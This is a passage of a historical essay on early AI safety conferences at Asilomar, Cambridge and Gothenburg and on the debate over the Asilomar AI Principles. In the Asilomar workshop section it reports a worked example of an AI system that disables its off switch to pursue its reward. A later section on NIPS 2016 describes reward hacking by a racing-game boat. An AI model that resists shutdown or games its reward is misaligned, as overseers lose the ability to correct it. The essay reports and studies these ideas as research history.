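Matthews also now places "much, much more" trust in the people who predicted transformative AI over a decade ago, partly because of their recent record. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews expected the actual figure to be between $650 billion and $700 billion. The three careers are weaker evidence, because he admits he does not remember everyone he met, and people who became famous are easier to remember. Matthews now works for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety that has changed its name. This gives him a reason to think well of the field, although anyone can check AI's progress since 2015.

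Readers of the essay on the movement's online forum mostly accepted that AI had turned out to matter. One long-standing sceptic admitted having been wrong about the pace of progress, but argued that AI's importance did not show that safety work had done any good. In the sceptic's view, companies would have studied how their models worked internally anyway, since customers do not want a product that nobody understands, and films had spread the idea of dangerous machines decades earlier. The sceptic suggested that the movement might have achieved more by sticking to malaria nets and hen welfare.

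Others disagreed, crediting the movement with helping to staff government safety institutes and independent testing organisations. They thought much of this would otherwise have happened later or not at all. One reader noted that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which the reader put at about $37.8 billion. If a good part of that goes to global health, the interest in AI that troubled Matthews in 2015 could lead to funding for many malaria nets. But Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, criticises the movement for these same ties to AI companies.

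The most serious objection was that early efforts on AI safety may have started the race to build powerful AI sooner and sped it up. The reader who raised it mentioned introductions for DeepMind's founders and support for OpenAI's founding, but had not studied the history closely enough to judge. Matthews had worried in 2015 that attempts to deal with the danger might bring it closer. Of his original doubts about AI, this one has perhaps held up best, but he did not return to it in the essay.

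## The Asilomar conference of January 2017

Two years after its Puerto Rico conference, the Future of Life Institute held a larger sequel at Asilomar. The 2015 open letter had only recommended research, but the organisers now wanted participants to agree on principles for how people should develop and use AI. A workshop and then a conference, "Beneficial AI 2017", ran from 3 to 8 January. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists more than 150 people, about twice the number in Puerto Rico, and omits at least one speaker, Hassabis. The best-known result is a set of 23 short statements, the Asilomar AI Principles.

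Participants again spoke in confidence, under an agreement the organisers nicknamed the "FrieNDA". But the institute posted videos or slides of most of the talks, so outsiders can learn much more about this meeting than about the one in Puerto Rico.

### The precedent of 1975

Asilomar is famous for a 1975 meeting of biologists, which the AAAI panel also had in mind when it met there in 2009. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical study of the principles, describes what the biologists did. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg called for a halt to research that combined DNA from different organisms until scientists understood the hazards better. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, spent four days at Asilomar working out how to resume. They recommended physical and biological barriers to contain new organisms.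 In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these recommendations into guidelines for its funding.

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 were writing rules for one technique, which they had agreed to stop using, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding. The participants in 2017 were discussing a whole field in which nobody had stopped work, and much of its progress came from companies such as Google and Facebook. They had no similar penalty to enforce whatever they agreed on, so they would have to rely on persuasion.

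### The workshop for grant holders

At the workshop on 4 and 5 January, holders of the 2015 grants reported on their work. The first day's talks covered verification, safe self-modification, and how machines might learn what people value. The second day's talks covered control, uncertainty, governance, and the training of new safety researchers. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Evans presented work on inferring the goals of people who are ignorant or inconsistent.

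Scott Alexander, who attended the conference, described some of the technical ideas in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). One addresses the worry that a machine would resist being shut down. An ordinary system treats its reward as the goal, so it loses out if someone switches it off. To avoid this, a system could instead treat its reward as evidence of what people want, and know that it may have misread that evidence.

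A calculation with invented numbers shows why this helps. The machine estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of benefiting people by 10 units and a 40 per cent chance of harming them by 10. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected gain is 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If it leaves the switch alone, and people use it only when the plan is bad, the expected gain is 6 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0), so the machine has a reason to let them decide. That reason gets weaker as the machine becomes more certain of the plan's value, and it can disappear if people are poor judges of the plan.

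The technical people Alexander met thought this was feasible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward, from the ground up. Alexander saw it as an example of Bostrom's case for starting early, since an idea like this is easier to build into a young field. It also partly answers Etzioni, who had thought the problem too remote to work on productively.

Several of the workshop's panels were about advanced AI. One debated whether anyone would ever build human-level AI. Another discussed whether self-improving systems would take off quickly, slowly or not at all, the question on which the AAAI panel and Yudkowsky had disagreed. On the second morning, Yudkowsky, Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI) and three others formed a "red team" to discuss what could go wrong.

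### The conference programme

The conference followed a reception on the evening of 5 January and lasted two and a half days. Its five sessions were each three hours long, as in Puerto Rico.

| Time | Session | Some of the speakers and panellists |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January, morning | Progress since Puerto Rico | Yoshua Bengio, Victoria Krakovna, Stuart Russell |
| 6 January, afternoon | Economics | Andrew Ng, Jeffrey Sachs, Eric Schmidt, Daniel Kahneman |
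| 7 January, morning | Creating human-level AI | Demis Hassabis, Ray Kurzweil, Yann LeCun, Oren Etzioni |
| 7 January, afternoon | Superintelligence: science or fiction? | Nick Bostrom, Shane Legg, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk |
| 8 January, morning | Law, policy and ethics | Kate Crawford, Steve Goose, Anthony Romero, Sam Altman |

Superintelligence again had one session in five. Alexander joked that the organisers had put it between respectable topics so that guests could say they had come to hear about unemployment and happened to be nearby when Musk spoke.

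Participants disagreed about whether the discussions were as balanced as the timetable. In Conn's *Anca Dragan Interview* (2017), Dragan, a Berkeley computer scientist, praised the range of topics and mentioned jobs and policy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld, of the University of Washington, recalled a lot of talk about superhuman AI and too little about nearer risks. His interviewer replied that Bengio had also found much of the conference focused on design flaws in AI, and was worried about deliberate misuse as well. Some of the difference may come from the two-hour breakout sessions on both full days, for which the timetable lists no topics.

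In the economics session, the organisers asked how automation could make people richer without leaving them short of income or purpose. Alexander reported that most of the economists thought machines were already putting people out of work. He suspected that economists who go to AI conferences are unusual, so he checked a wider panel of experts, who were uncertain but leaned the same way. One economist at the session expanded on the familiar comparison between workers and horses. The stirrup and the railway both increased the number of horses, even though trains took over long journeys, but the car reduced it. A technology can therefore create work for decades before a later one removes it. Many participants hoped that unemployed truck drivers could learn to program, which now looks less promising because programming has become one of the things AI systems do best.

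In the session on human-level AI, LeCun gave a talk, which Weld named as a highlight, on how to extend deep networks into systems with the full capabilities of an agent. The reply to his 2015 argument about self-preservation applies to such systems.

The superintelligence session had two panels. In one, nine people discussed what would probably follow human-level AI and what they would like to follow it. In the other, six others discussed technical research. Three of those six worked at DeepMind or OpenAI, so by 2017 some of the companies trying to build advanced AI employed people who spoke publicly about its safety. Bostrom's talk connected control with governance. Alexander explained the connection with an example of two teams that are equally close to superintelligence. If finishing first brings a huge advantage, both teams will probably skip the safety tests, even if each would rather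 be careful.

### Critics and newcomers

LeCun, Etzioni and Ng, who had all publicly expressed doubts about the dangers of superintelligence, were on panels at Asilomar. None of them is named in the Future of Life Institute's caption to the Puerto Rico group photograph. Weld was also new, as were Romero, who headed the American Civil Liberties Union, and Goose of Human Rights Watch, which wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons. Crawford, a critic of the AI industry, joined the panel on law with Altman of OpenAI and Google's general counsel. An official from an American intelligence research agency and another from a United Nations crime institute discussed policy.

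Alexander noted that most participants were American or European, and that they realised they had few contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. This was a serious weakness because the meeting was concerned with arms races.

In Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), Selman said he found "much more agreement" about the importance of AI safety than in Puerto Rico. Alexander called the conference partly a "coming-out party" for the subject. One of the most popular talks was about breaking the taboo on it, and included the story of a young researcher who hid an interest in AI safety from a professor, then learned that the professor was secretly working on it too. But Alexander also suspected that the meeting made everyone believe there was agreement "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". The vote on the principles partly tested whether it did.

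### How the participants wrote the principles

The organisers described the process in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017):

1. They reviewed reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, and compiled a long list of views on how people should manage it.
2. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into a set of principles.
3. Before the meeting they surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and additions, and then revised the list significantly.
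4. At Asilomar small groups discussed the revised list. They improved some principles, added several, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same one.
5. The organisers surveyed all the attendees on every version, and kept only principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Patrick Lin, a philosopher who took part, compared this to a "meta-analysis" of earlier proposals. The discussions varied from table to table. Alexander called most of the drafts "generic platitudes" and thought the group at his table, moderated by a Harvard philosopher, reached the right answer. Friends at other tables saw people roll their eyes or become very emotional, and Alexander's girlfriend reported that some tables nearly came to blows. Selman remembered a calmer lunch at which most of the principles sounded reasonable.

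### What a 90 per cent threshold selects for

Any group larger than a tenth of the voters could block a proposal, so if 150 people voted, sixteen objectors were enough. Participants included both people who thought superintelligence was the greatest danger facing humanity and people who thought it a distraction. A statement that superintelligence was likely this century, or that companies should spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety, would probably have failed. Proposals that were conditional or used words like "appropriate" had a much better chance.

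The principle on risks in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) calls for "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact", especially for catastrophic or existential risks. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defended it in Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017), arguing that nothing could matter more than avoiding extermination. Weld asked how anyone could disagree with the principle, but did not think people should spend much time on existential risk from AI. Both men signed, but because "commensurate" leaves readers to judge the size of the risk, Yampolskiy was endorsing a much larger effort than Weld was.

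The vote also did not measure how much people cared about a principle, so a proposal that 85 per cent thought vital would have failed, while one that 95 per cent thought harmless would have passed. Weld, who was "a little bit torn" about signing, complained that the list did not reflect which principles mattered most. He added that many of them would be just as true of biotechnology or pesticides.

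Still, the participants accepted wording that the organisers had kept out of the 2015 letter. Five of the 23 principles, under the heading "Longer-term Issues", refer openly to superintelligence, existential risks and self-improving systems. At least nine in ten of those attending, a group that included well-known sceptics, were willing to support this language. In two years, researchers had become more willing to discuss these subjects, though their expectations about what would happen had not necessarily changed.

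### Capability Caution

Principle 19 is that, because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". As a scientist, Weld agreed, since he opposed any unjustified assumptions. But he thought the principle implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, and he feared that this would distract from job losses and from terrorists who might use AI to kill people.

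Yampolskiy defended the principle by comparing it to cryptography, where designers assume the worst case. He argued that AI safety researchers should likewise assume that AI will become as capable as possible, and that if they turn out to be wrong, "we will still be in great shape". This overlooks Weld's point that time and money spent preparing for the worst case are not available for other problems. Yampolskiy also went further than the text, because refusing to assume an upper limit is different from assuming that there is none. Selman's interpretation is closer to the wording. He thought recent progress might not continue, but that it would be wrong to plan as if it would stop.

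Weld argued more convincingly that a system's danger depends less on its intelligence than on how much it can do without supervision. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of an automated system much less intelligent than AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, which could not hurt anyone. He also expected computers to surpass people at many specific tasks, such as driving or radiology, long before they had general intelligence. These points support early work on constraints and on systems that can explain their decisions, both of which would also be useful for superintelligence. The progress of AI since 2017 has vindicated the caution against assuming upper limits on AI. Weld had accepted that caution but disagreed about priorities, which the principle does not address.

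### The arms race in autonomous weapons

Principle 18 reads in full, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." The Future of Life Institute (2017) explained in a weekly series on the principles that this principle applies only to weapons. Under another principle, teams that develop AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

Weld hoped there would be no such race but objected that the principle has no "operational form". A race takes at least two countries, so each can blame the other. A government can say that it is only making its weapons more accurate and that there would be no race if its rival relaxed, so both could endorse the principle and keep building. Selman similarly distinguished between whether a race "should" be avoided and whether it "can" be. He saw the principle's main value as starting a discussion among governments, like earlier ones about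 atomic and biological weapons.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, thought the race had already begun. He worried about "stupid AI", meaning weapons that could not tell soldiers from civilians and that terrorists or despots might use. Yampolskiy thought such a race could end in extinction, but people who give no thought to superintelligence can be just as alarmed by it.

In July 2018 the institute turned the idea into a pledge, whose signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 companies and groups and 2,400 individuals had signed, according to Common Dreams (2018). The pledge partly answers Weld, because a company either makes such weapons or it doesn't, whatever its competitors do. But it does not bind governments or arms manufacturers that never signed, so the signatories also called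 for laws. In September 2026 the institute co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding treaty to begin that November.

### Superintelligence and the common good

The last principle permits superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and for the benefit of everyone "rather than one state or organization". The second condition may be the most useful, because if the winner of a race to superintelligence had to share the benefits, losing would be less of a disaster and each team would have less reason to skip its safety tests.

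However, the principle is about purposes. Almost any company can sincerely say that it is working for humanity, and a superintelligence built with the best intentions might still escape control. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures", but only for systems that improve or copy themselves. The participants also did not say whose ideals count or who would check. Lin told Gizmodo that people at Asilomar often spoke of giving AI human values but hardly discussed which ones. He pointed out that a system perfectly aligned with the wrong values would be terrible. Yampolskiy added that people do not share one set of values, and that the values they do share change over time.

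In September 2025 the institute published a much stricter statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The 2017 principle only required a developer to have good aims, which are harder to measure than scientists' opinions or public support.

### Signatures and objections

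The principles had more than 1,500 signatures by the end of January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). When Gizmodo reported on them, nearly 2,300 people had signed, including 880 AI or robotics researchers. The total had reached 5,720 by June 2023 and was unchanged when the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence had more than 106,000 signatures, which suggests that either people had stopped signing the principles or the institute had stopped counting.

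Gizmodo also raised the two most common objections: the principles are vague, and a developer who breaks them faces no consequences. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, saw vagueness as a strength at that stage. He hoped people would interpret "beneficial intelligence" in many ways, as long as developers thought about what their tools would do and did not simply make them faster. This is a fair defence of a first draft, and Walsh also called the list "a work in progress". But the version that Californian legislators quoted in 2023 was almost word for word the same as the 2017 one.

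Lin replied that norms affect behaviour even when no legal penalties enforce them. He gave the example of the United States, which had never joined the treaty against anti-personnel landmines but largely followed it because breaking such a strong norm would be politically damaging. Gizmodo doubted that this would restrain a company whose AI was making unprecedented profits. The example has also become weaker, because the United States agreed in November 2024 to supply such mines to Ukraine. Norms can matter, but they tend to fail when the stakes are high, as they would be in a race to superintelligence.

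Blue and Hogan are more concerned with who wrote the principles. They argue that the Asilomar model lets the people who develop a technology decide which of its dangers deserve attention, and leaves the public to react. Berg himself had warned in 2008 that such self-regulation would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. Participants at a 2000 meeting on the legacy of the 1975 conference had already concluded that commercial interests and polarised opinions made the original model unsuitable. These are good objections to a list written largely by invited guests from universities and AI companies. The Future of Life Institute let anyone sign the principles, and its *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017) discusses how to give the public a say, but by then the list was finished.

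They are less convincing about the conference itself, which they describe as focused on existential risk and "doomsday speculations". Four of the five sessions had other subjects, and the principles cover personal privacy, explanations for judicial decisions, and shared prosperity. They also put attendance at over 1,000 and name Meredith Whittaker among the absent critics, although the caption to the group photograph includes Whittaker. They are right, however, that the principles pay little attention to people AI systems already harm. Participants discussed biased algorithms, but none of the 23 principles mentions discrimination by race or sex.

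### Later influence

California's legislature endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution on 30 August 2018, without a dissenting vote. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the endorsement historic but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". A second non-binding resolution, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), supported them as "guiding values" and went to a judiciary committee that August. The resolution's outcome is unclear. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024, but the legislative session ended that day, and the entry may record only the session's end.

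The Future of Life Institute has also claimed that later efforts, including the AI principles of the OECD and the engineering association IEEE, built on Asilomar. Blue and Hogan agree that the list helped set the agenda for later ones. But the IEEE had begun its effort before Asilomar, as Gizmodo noted at the time. Similar wording is also poor evidence of influence, since the organisers had distilled their list from earlier reports that later authors could have used too. For the same reason, a requirement for human control or transparency in a company policy or law of 2025 or 2026 does not show that Asilomar influenced it.

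Yampolskiy's 2017 prediction that within a decade people would consider the conference as important as the one in 1975 looks too generous, with the decade almost over. The biologists' recommendations became conditions for research money within about a year. By contrast, the institute complained in its open letter of March 2023 that AI developers were not following one of its central principles, that people should plan for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources". The letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

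The institute has since turned to legislation. In October 2025 it publicised a finding that three-quarters of American adults wanted AI development strongly regulated, as medicines are, rather than left to industry self-regulation. In February 2026, during the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic over military use of the company's models, Tegmark said people should not have to depend on a company's own rules for their safety and basic rights, and asked lawmakers to write the limits into law.

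## The academic meetings in Cambridge in 2016 and Gothenburg in 2017

Three weeks before the Asilomar conference, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) held a three-day meeting in Cambridge, with one day on AI. The following September, researchers in Gothenburg began a two-month programme on threats to humanity, where most of the lectures were also on subjects other than AI. Academics ran both and published the results mainly as journal papers. Both were easier to get into than Puerto Rico or Asilomar, since early-career researchers could submit papers to the Cambridge meeting and anyone could register for the public part of the Gothenburg programme.

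### Three days and three questions in Cambridge

The first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk took place at Clare College from 12 to 14 December 2016, according to CRASSH (2016), the university's humanities research centre. The organisers gave one day each to machine intelligence, environmental risks and bioengineering. CSER lists three themes that they wanted speakers to explore in every field, which amount to these questions:

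- What do researchers now understand about the risks and how to reduce them?
- What can people learn from past efforts to deal with these risks in universities, industry and government?
- What should the people working on them do next?

The second question was the main reason to bring the fields together, because some were much older than others. Biologists had been arguing about dangerous experiments since the 1970s, and environmental scientists had seen some treaties succeed and others fail. AI safety, however, had been respectable for about two years. The University of Cambridge (2016) said in its announcement that these communities "still have much to learn from one another".

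The table shows the lectures on the three main subjects in the recordings that CRASSH's *Managing Emerging Risks* (2017) lists.

| Day | Speaker | Lecture |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Artificial Intelligence: Taking the long run seriously |
| 12 December | Toby Walsh | The Limits of AI |
| 12 December | Victoria Krakovna | AI Safety: Past, Present, Future |
| 13 December | Peter Kareiva | Avoiding Species Extinction |
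| 13 December | Tim Newbold | Land Use, Biodiversity Loss and Possible Impacts on Ecosystem Function |
| 13 December | Tim Palmer | Climate Change: Catastrophe, Hoax or Just "Lukewarm"? |
| 14 December | Jo Husbands | Competing Catastrophes (on research open to misuse) |
| 14 December | Sam Weiss Evans | Words of Caution on Making Objects of Security Concern |
| 14 December | Zabta Shinwari | Young Researchers and Responsible Conduct of Science |

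Two more recorded lectures, by Claire Craig of the Royal Society and Rowan Douglas of the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, were about managing extreme risks generally. AI therefore had three of the eleven recorded lectures. The organisers had fixed the equal split in advance, so this share is weak evidence of how dangerous they thought AI was. Nuclear war did not have its own day.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the conference as part of a CSER research programme, "Managing Extreme Technological Risk", and the Future of Life Institute and the Hauser-Raspe Foundation gave additional support. Despite its name, the programme also covered environmental risks, so the conference's environmental day matched work that its main funder was already supporting. In *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, a transcript that the Templeton World Charity Foundation published, a member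 of the Cambridge team describes how feedback loops might turn two degrees of warming into six, and names the loss of species as another threat.

### Krakovna and Walsh on AI

Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was on the conference's organising committee. Beth Barnes took notes at the talks and summarised them in *What can x-risk learn from established fields?* (2017), warning that the notes might contain mistakes. Barnes wrote that talking about AI safety could get a person labelled a crackpot about five years earlier, but that leading AI researchers now openly supported it. Krakovna attributed this change to bringing the key people together in relaxed surroundings in Puerto Rico, the Chatham House rule, and a concrete research agenda that tied the problems to mainstream technical work.

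Krakovna's explanation gives much of the credit to a conference that her own institute had organised. Selman had put more weight on the progress of machine perception. The two explanations are compatible, since better technology gave researchers a reason to reconsider and a private meeting let them do so without risking their reputations. But Krakovna's list leaves out the technical progress, which no organiser could have planned.

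Krakovna recommended a "portfolio" approach, in which different organisations try different tactics in the hope that at least one succeeds. If five independent efforts each had a 20 per cent chance of success, there would be a 67 per cent chance of at least one succeeding (1 − 0.8^5). The benefit shrinks if the efforts tend to fail together, which was a real possibility in a field where a few organisations shared advisers, donors and ideas.

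Krakovna also wanted safety researchers to keep talking informally to individual colleagues, and to present technical work at the main machine learning conferences. *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) describes one of these conferences, attended by almost 6,000 people in Barcelona that December. DeepMind and OpenAI had each announced a free collection of simulated environments for training and testing AI systems. OpenAI had already used its collection to demonstrate "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The example was a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Such environments make safety problems easier to study, but they also help people train more capable systems, so joining mainstream machine learning research revived Matthews's worry that safety work might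 speed up the technology.

Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, spoke on the limits of AI. Ten months earlier, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) had given six reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. One is that thinking faster is not the same as being more intelligent, since a dog that thought much faster still could not play chess. Another is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving oneself, and learning programs had shown much more ability to do tasks than to improve themselves. Walsh also argued that physical limits might apply to intelligence, and that some problems grow harder so quickly that even exponentially faster computers barely help.

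Perhaps the most important of the six is diminishing returns. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale and its first redesign adds 10 points. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the score never passes 120. Walsh added that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale used to measure it, because exponential growth on an ordinary scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one.

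The argument shows that self-improvement need not lead to runaway growth, but it does not establish where the improvement would stop. If the first redesign added 1,000 points, the same halving would take the machine to 2,100. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered Walsh's six reasons one by one. He reached similar conclusions but thought an explosion more likely than Walsh did. He also noted that Walsh did not deny that AI could surpass human intelligence. They disagreed about speed, and even a slow rise could leave people with machines more capable than themselves.

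### Kareiva on the loss of species

Kareiva, who directed an environmental institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, spoke about avoiding extinctions. Micu (2018), in *Ignorance is more deadly than evil, despite what blockbusters show*, noted that a later paper drew on the lecture. In that paper, *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, Kareiva and Carranza asked which kinds of environmental damage could end civilisation, and concluded that the loss of species is a moral and spiritual loss "but perhaps not an existential risk".

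Kareiva and Carranza knew that most conservation scientists would be uncomfortable with this. Other scientists had proposed that losing more than 0.001 per cent of species a year was unsafe, but Kareiva and Carranza found little evidence for a threshold at that rate. Experiments that link fewer species to poorer plant growth are small and local. The number of species in a given place often stays the same while the world total falls, because newcomers replace those that disappear. Kareiva and Carranza thought the planet might lose half its species, but they could not identify how this would destroy civilisation if local numbers held up.

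Kareiva and Carranza were much more worried about climate change, because of its feedback loops. Warming melts ice that would have reflected sunlight, which causes more warming, and long delays between emissions and harm weaken the pressure to act. A food shortage, by contrast, does not make people eat more, and Britain passed laws against air pollution soon after the London smog of 1952 killed 12,000 people. Separate problems can also combine, as in 2017, when exceptional rain damaged the spillways of the ageing Oroville Dam in California and about 190,000 people had to leave their homes. Kareiva and Carranza therefore thought the greatest environmental danger came from interactions that nobody had yet noticed. Their reasoning implies that an unfamiliar risk deserves study even if nobody can show how it would unfold, which is also a common argument for AI safety research.

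Barnes's notes on a conservation lecture, probably Kareiva's, include a more concrete warning. Scientists spent $250 million finding out why salmon were declining in the Snake River in the north-western United States. They concluded that removing dams would not be enough to save the fish, but dams had caught the public's attention, and publicity and eventual spending concentrated on them.

Barnes drew a more doubtful lesson from a study, cited by another speaker, which found that people cooperate much less well when they are unsure where a tipping point lies than when they are unsure how bad the damage would be. Barnes suggested motivating people with clear thresholds, even artificial ones. But once the world crosses an invented threshold and nothing dramatic happens, people have less reason to believe the next warning. Carbon dioxide, for example, had already passed the proposed safe limit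 of 350 parts per million, and Kareiva and Carranza knew of no solid evidence that existential risk rises at that point.

Douglas described a field with much better numbers. In the 1990s reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, adopted detailed models of disasters that many people had thought impossible to model. Disasters were unusually expensive in 2011, but prices stayed the same because the losses were within the range the models had predicted. Barnes wondered where else insurance could reduce existential risks, for instance by making the developers of a risky technology pay for the danger. This might work for a laboratory accident. But superintelligence has no record of losses that insurers could use to check a model, as they use past storms to check hurricane models, and an insurance policy against extinction would have no surviving claimants.

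### Weiss Evans on security concerns

Weiss Evans, of the Harvard Kennedy School, spoke on the last day about how people come to treat something as a security concern. Six days later he submitted a paper on the same question, *The Construction of New Security Concerns in the Life Sciences* (Evans, 2017), to the American national academies. It started from an admission by the US government's biosecurity advisers that virtually all research in the life sciences could serve harmful purposes as well as good ones. The government had chosen to oversee only a small category of especially worrying experiments.

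Evans objected that this encourages scientists to think everything outside the category is harmless. A fixed list also goes out of date and can miss work that falls between fields, such as automated gene sequencing, which is as much computer science as biology. He wanted biologists and intelligence officials to decide together what deserves concern, and to keep reconsidering it. He also wanted universities to teach students about security from the start. He saw public arguments about dangerous research as a chance to learn what risks people would accept, rather than a sign that they had lost trust in science.

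A laboratory can at least learn from a list what it must do, whereas continual discussion might produce no decision. Evans partly met this objection by keeping the existing rules for experiments that nearly everyone considers dangerous. He also thought that every appeal to the Asilomar meeting of 1975, the most famous example of scientists regulating themselves, strengthens the idea that science is separate from society. The Future of Life Institute was about to make such an appeal by holding its AI conference at Asilomar.

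### The Cambridge papers

The main written record of the conference is a set of fourteen papers in the journal *Futures*. None was mainly about AI, possibly because AI researchers generally publish at their own conferences. Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues described "boring apocalypses", in which civilisation declines slowly without any spectacular disaster. John Halstead asked whether research on cooling the planet artificially would raise or lower existential risk. Researchers on the Human Brain Project came closest to discussing superintelligence, calling speculation about general AI "somewhat premature" and a distraction from the specialised systems already spreading.

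In their introduction, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that too much attention to some risks can blind people to others. They also suspected that their own community had studied slow or cascading disasters too little because they are hard to study. In a paper, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan recommended a cross-party group on future generations in the British parliament, and they launched one in January 2018. The group was modest in form, and according to Barnes's notes on their work, less ambitious bodies for future generations had survived longer, while governments had tended to abolish more powerful ones after an election.

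### Two months in Gothenburg

Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg ran a guest programme, "Existential risk to humanity", from 1 September to 31 October 2017. Sandberg was its scientific leader, and Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers, was the host. More than thirty researchers planned to visit for at least a week each, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Researchers take a holistic approach to threats to humanity*. These visits left more time to return to an argument than the other conferences, which had lasted a few days at most. There were seminars every day, and Häggström (2019) recalled in *Our special issue on existential risk to humanity is now published* that they tended to go on for hours.

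The organisers also planned a full-day exercise for 6 September, in which people from universities, government and companies would practise responding to a collapse in world food production. Later that month Sandberg gave a talk for Petrov Day, which commemorates a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. He discussed how hard it is to estimate the risk of nuclear war from history. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to observe it, so decades without nuclear war are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. This distortion is smaller if most nuclear wars would leave survivors, which the speakers in Oxford had believed they would.

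The open workshop took place at Chalmers on 7 and 8 September, with about 80 participants and 13 lectures. Sandberg (2017) lists the titles, and four are plainly about AI:

- Thore Husfeldt, on whether apocalyptic scenarios about AI are plausible and useful
- Roman Yampolskiy, on AI as an existential risk
- Stuart Armstrong, on practical ways of making AI safe
- Katja Grace, on the evidence about AI's future

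Four of the 13 lectures in Gothenburg, or 31 per cent, were about AI. Including Robin Hanson's lecture on disasters in an "age of em", a future in which emulated human minds run on computers, raises the share to 38 per cent. The other eight covered subjects including tipping points, food without sunlight, people who might deliberately cause a catastrophe, and international governance. Häggström, the host, named AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology as possible sources of the most serious new risks, so the breadth of the programme does not mean that he thought AI unimportant.

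Some discussions were relevant to the calculations of astronomical stakes that Matthews had criticised. According to Sandberg, participants challenged the assumption that a good future must contain as many people as possible, and discussed "modest futures" as an alternative to grand ones. Someone who wants humanity to continue at its present size still has good reason to prevent extinction, but that reason no longer depends on 10^52 future lives. Participants also asked how to weigh extinction against "suffering risks", the risks of futures with astronomical amounts of suffering. If such futures are likely enough, preventing extinction is not obviously the best way to improve the long term.

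Armstrong spoke about a problem with machines that learn values by watching people. The same behaviour can fit many combinations of what a person wants and how well the person pursues it. A chess player who loses may have wanted to win but made mistakes, or wanted to lose and played perfectly. More observations of the same kind do not distinguish between these explanations, so designers must add assumptions about how people reason.

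### Kuhlemann on "sexy" and "unsexy" risks

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and doctoral candidate at University College London, asked in her lecture why some catastrophic risks are "sexier" than others. Her answer addressed the priorities of people who study existential risk. She gave a talk in Cambridge the next year, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (Kuhlemann, 2019). According to its summary, sexy risks get more money and air time. People neglect unsexy risks, play them down or describe them as something else, although some may be far more urgent.

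*A gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting* describes sexy risks as neat to analyse and focused on technology, and unsexy ones as gradual and driven by behaviour. A superintelligence escaping control would be a single event with an identifiable cause, and engineers can start looking for a solution. Overpopulation results gradually from billions of private decisions and adds to many other problems, including emissions and water shortages.

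In her published paper, *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, Kuhlemann (2019) attributed the neglect to the three things named in the title. She argued that complexity hides a problem's causes, that creeping normalcy gets people used to gradual change, and that conceit, a failure of imagination, leads them to assume they will find a way out. As an invented example of creeping normalcy, if a region loses 1 per cent of its fertile soil each year, half will be gone in about 70 years, but no farmer will ever see a year much worse than the last. Kuhlemann considered overpopulation the most unsexy and pervasive global catastrophic risk. She also questioned whether existential risks are so much more pressing than other global catastrophic risks.

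Kuhlemann (2018) acknowledged that population growth was slowing, but argued that the existing population was already unsustainable and should be reduced, not just stabilised. She expected 11 billion people towards the end of the century and further growth in the next. In 2024 the United Nations instead projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, followed by a slow decline. This weakens her forecast, but not her claim that today's population is too large.

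### How well the argument holds

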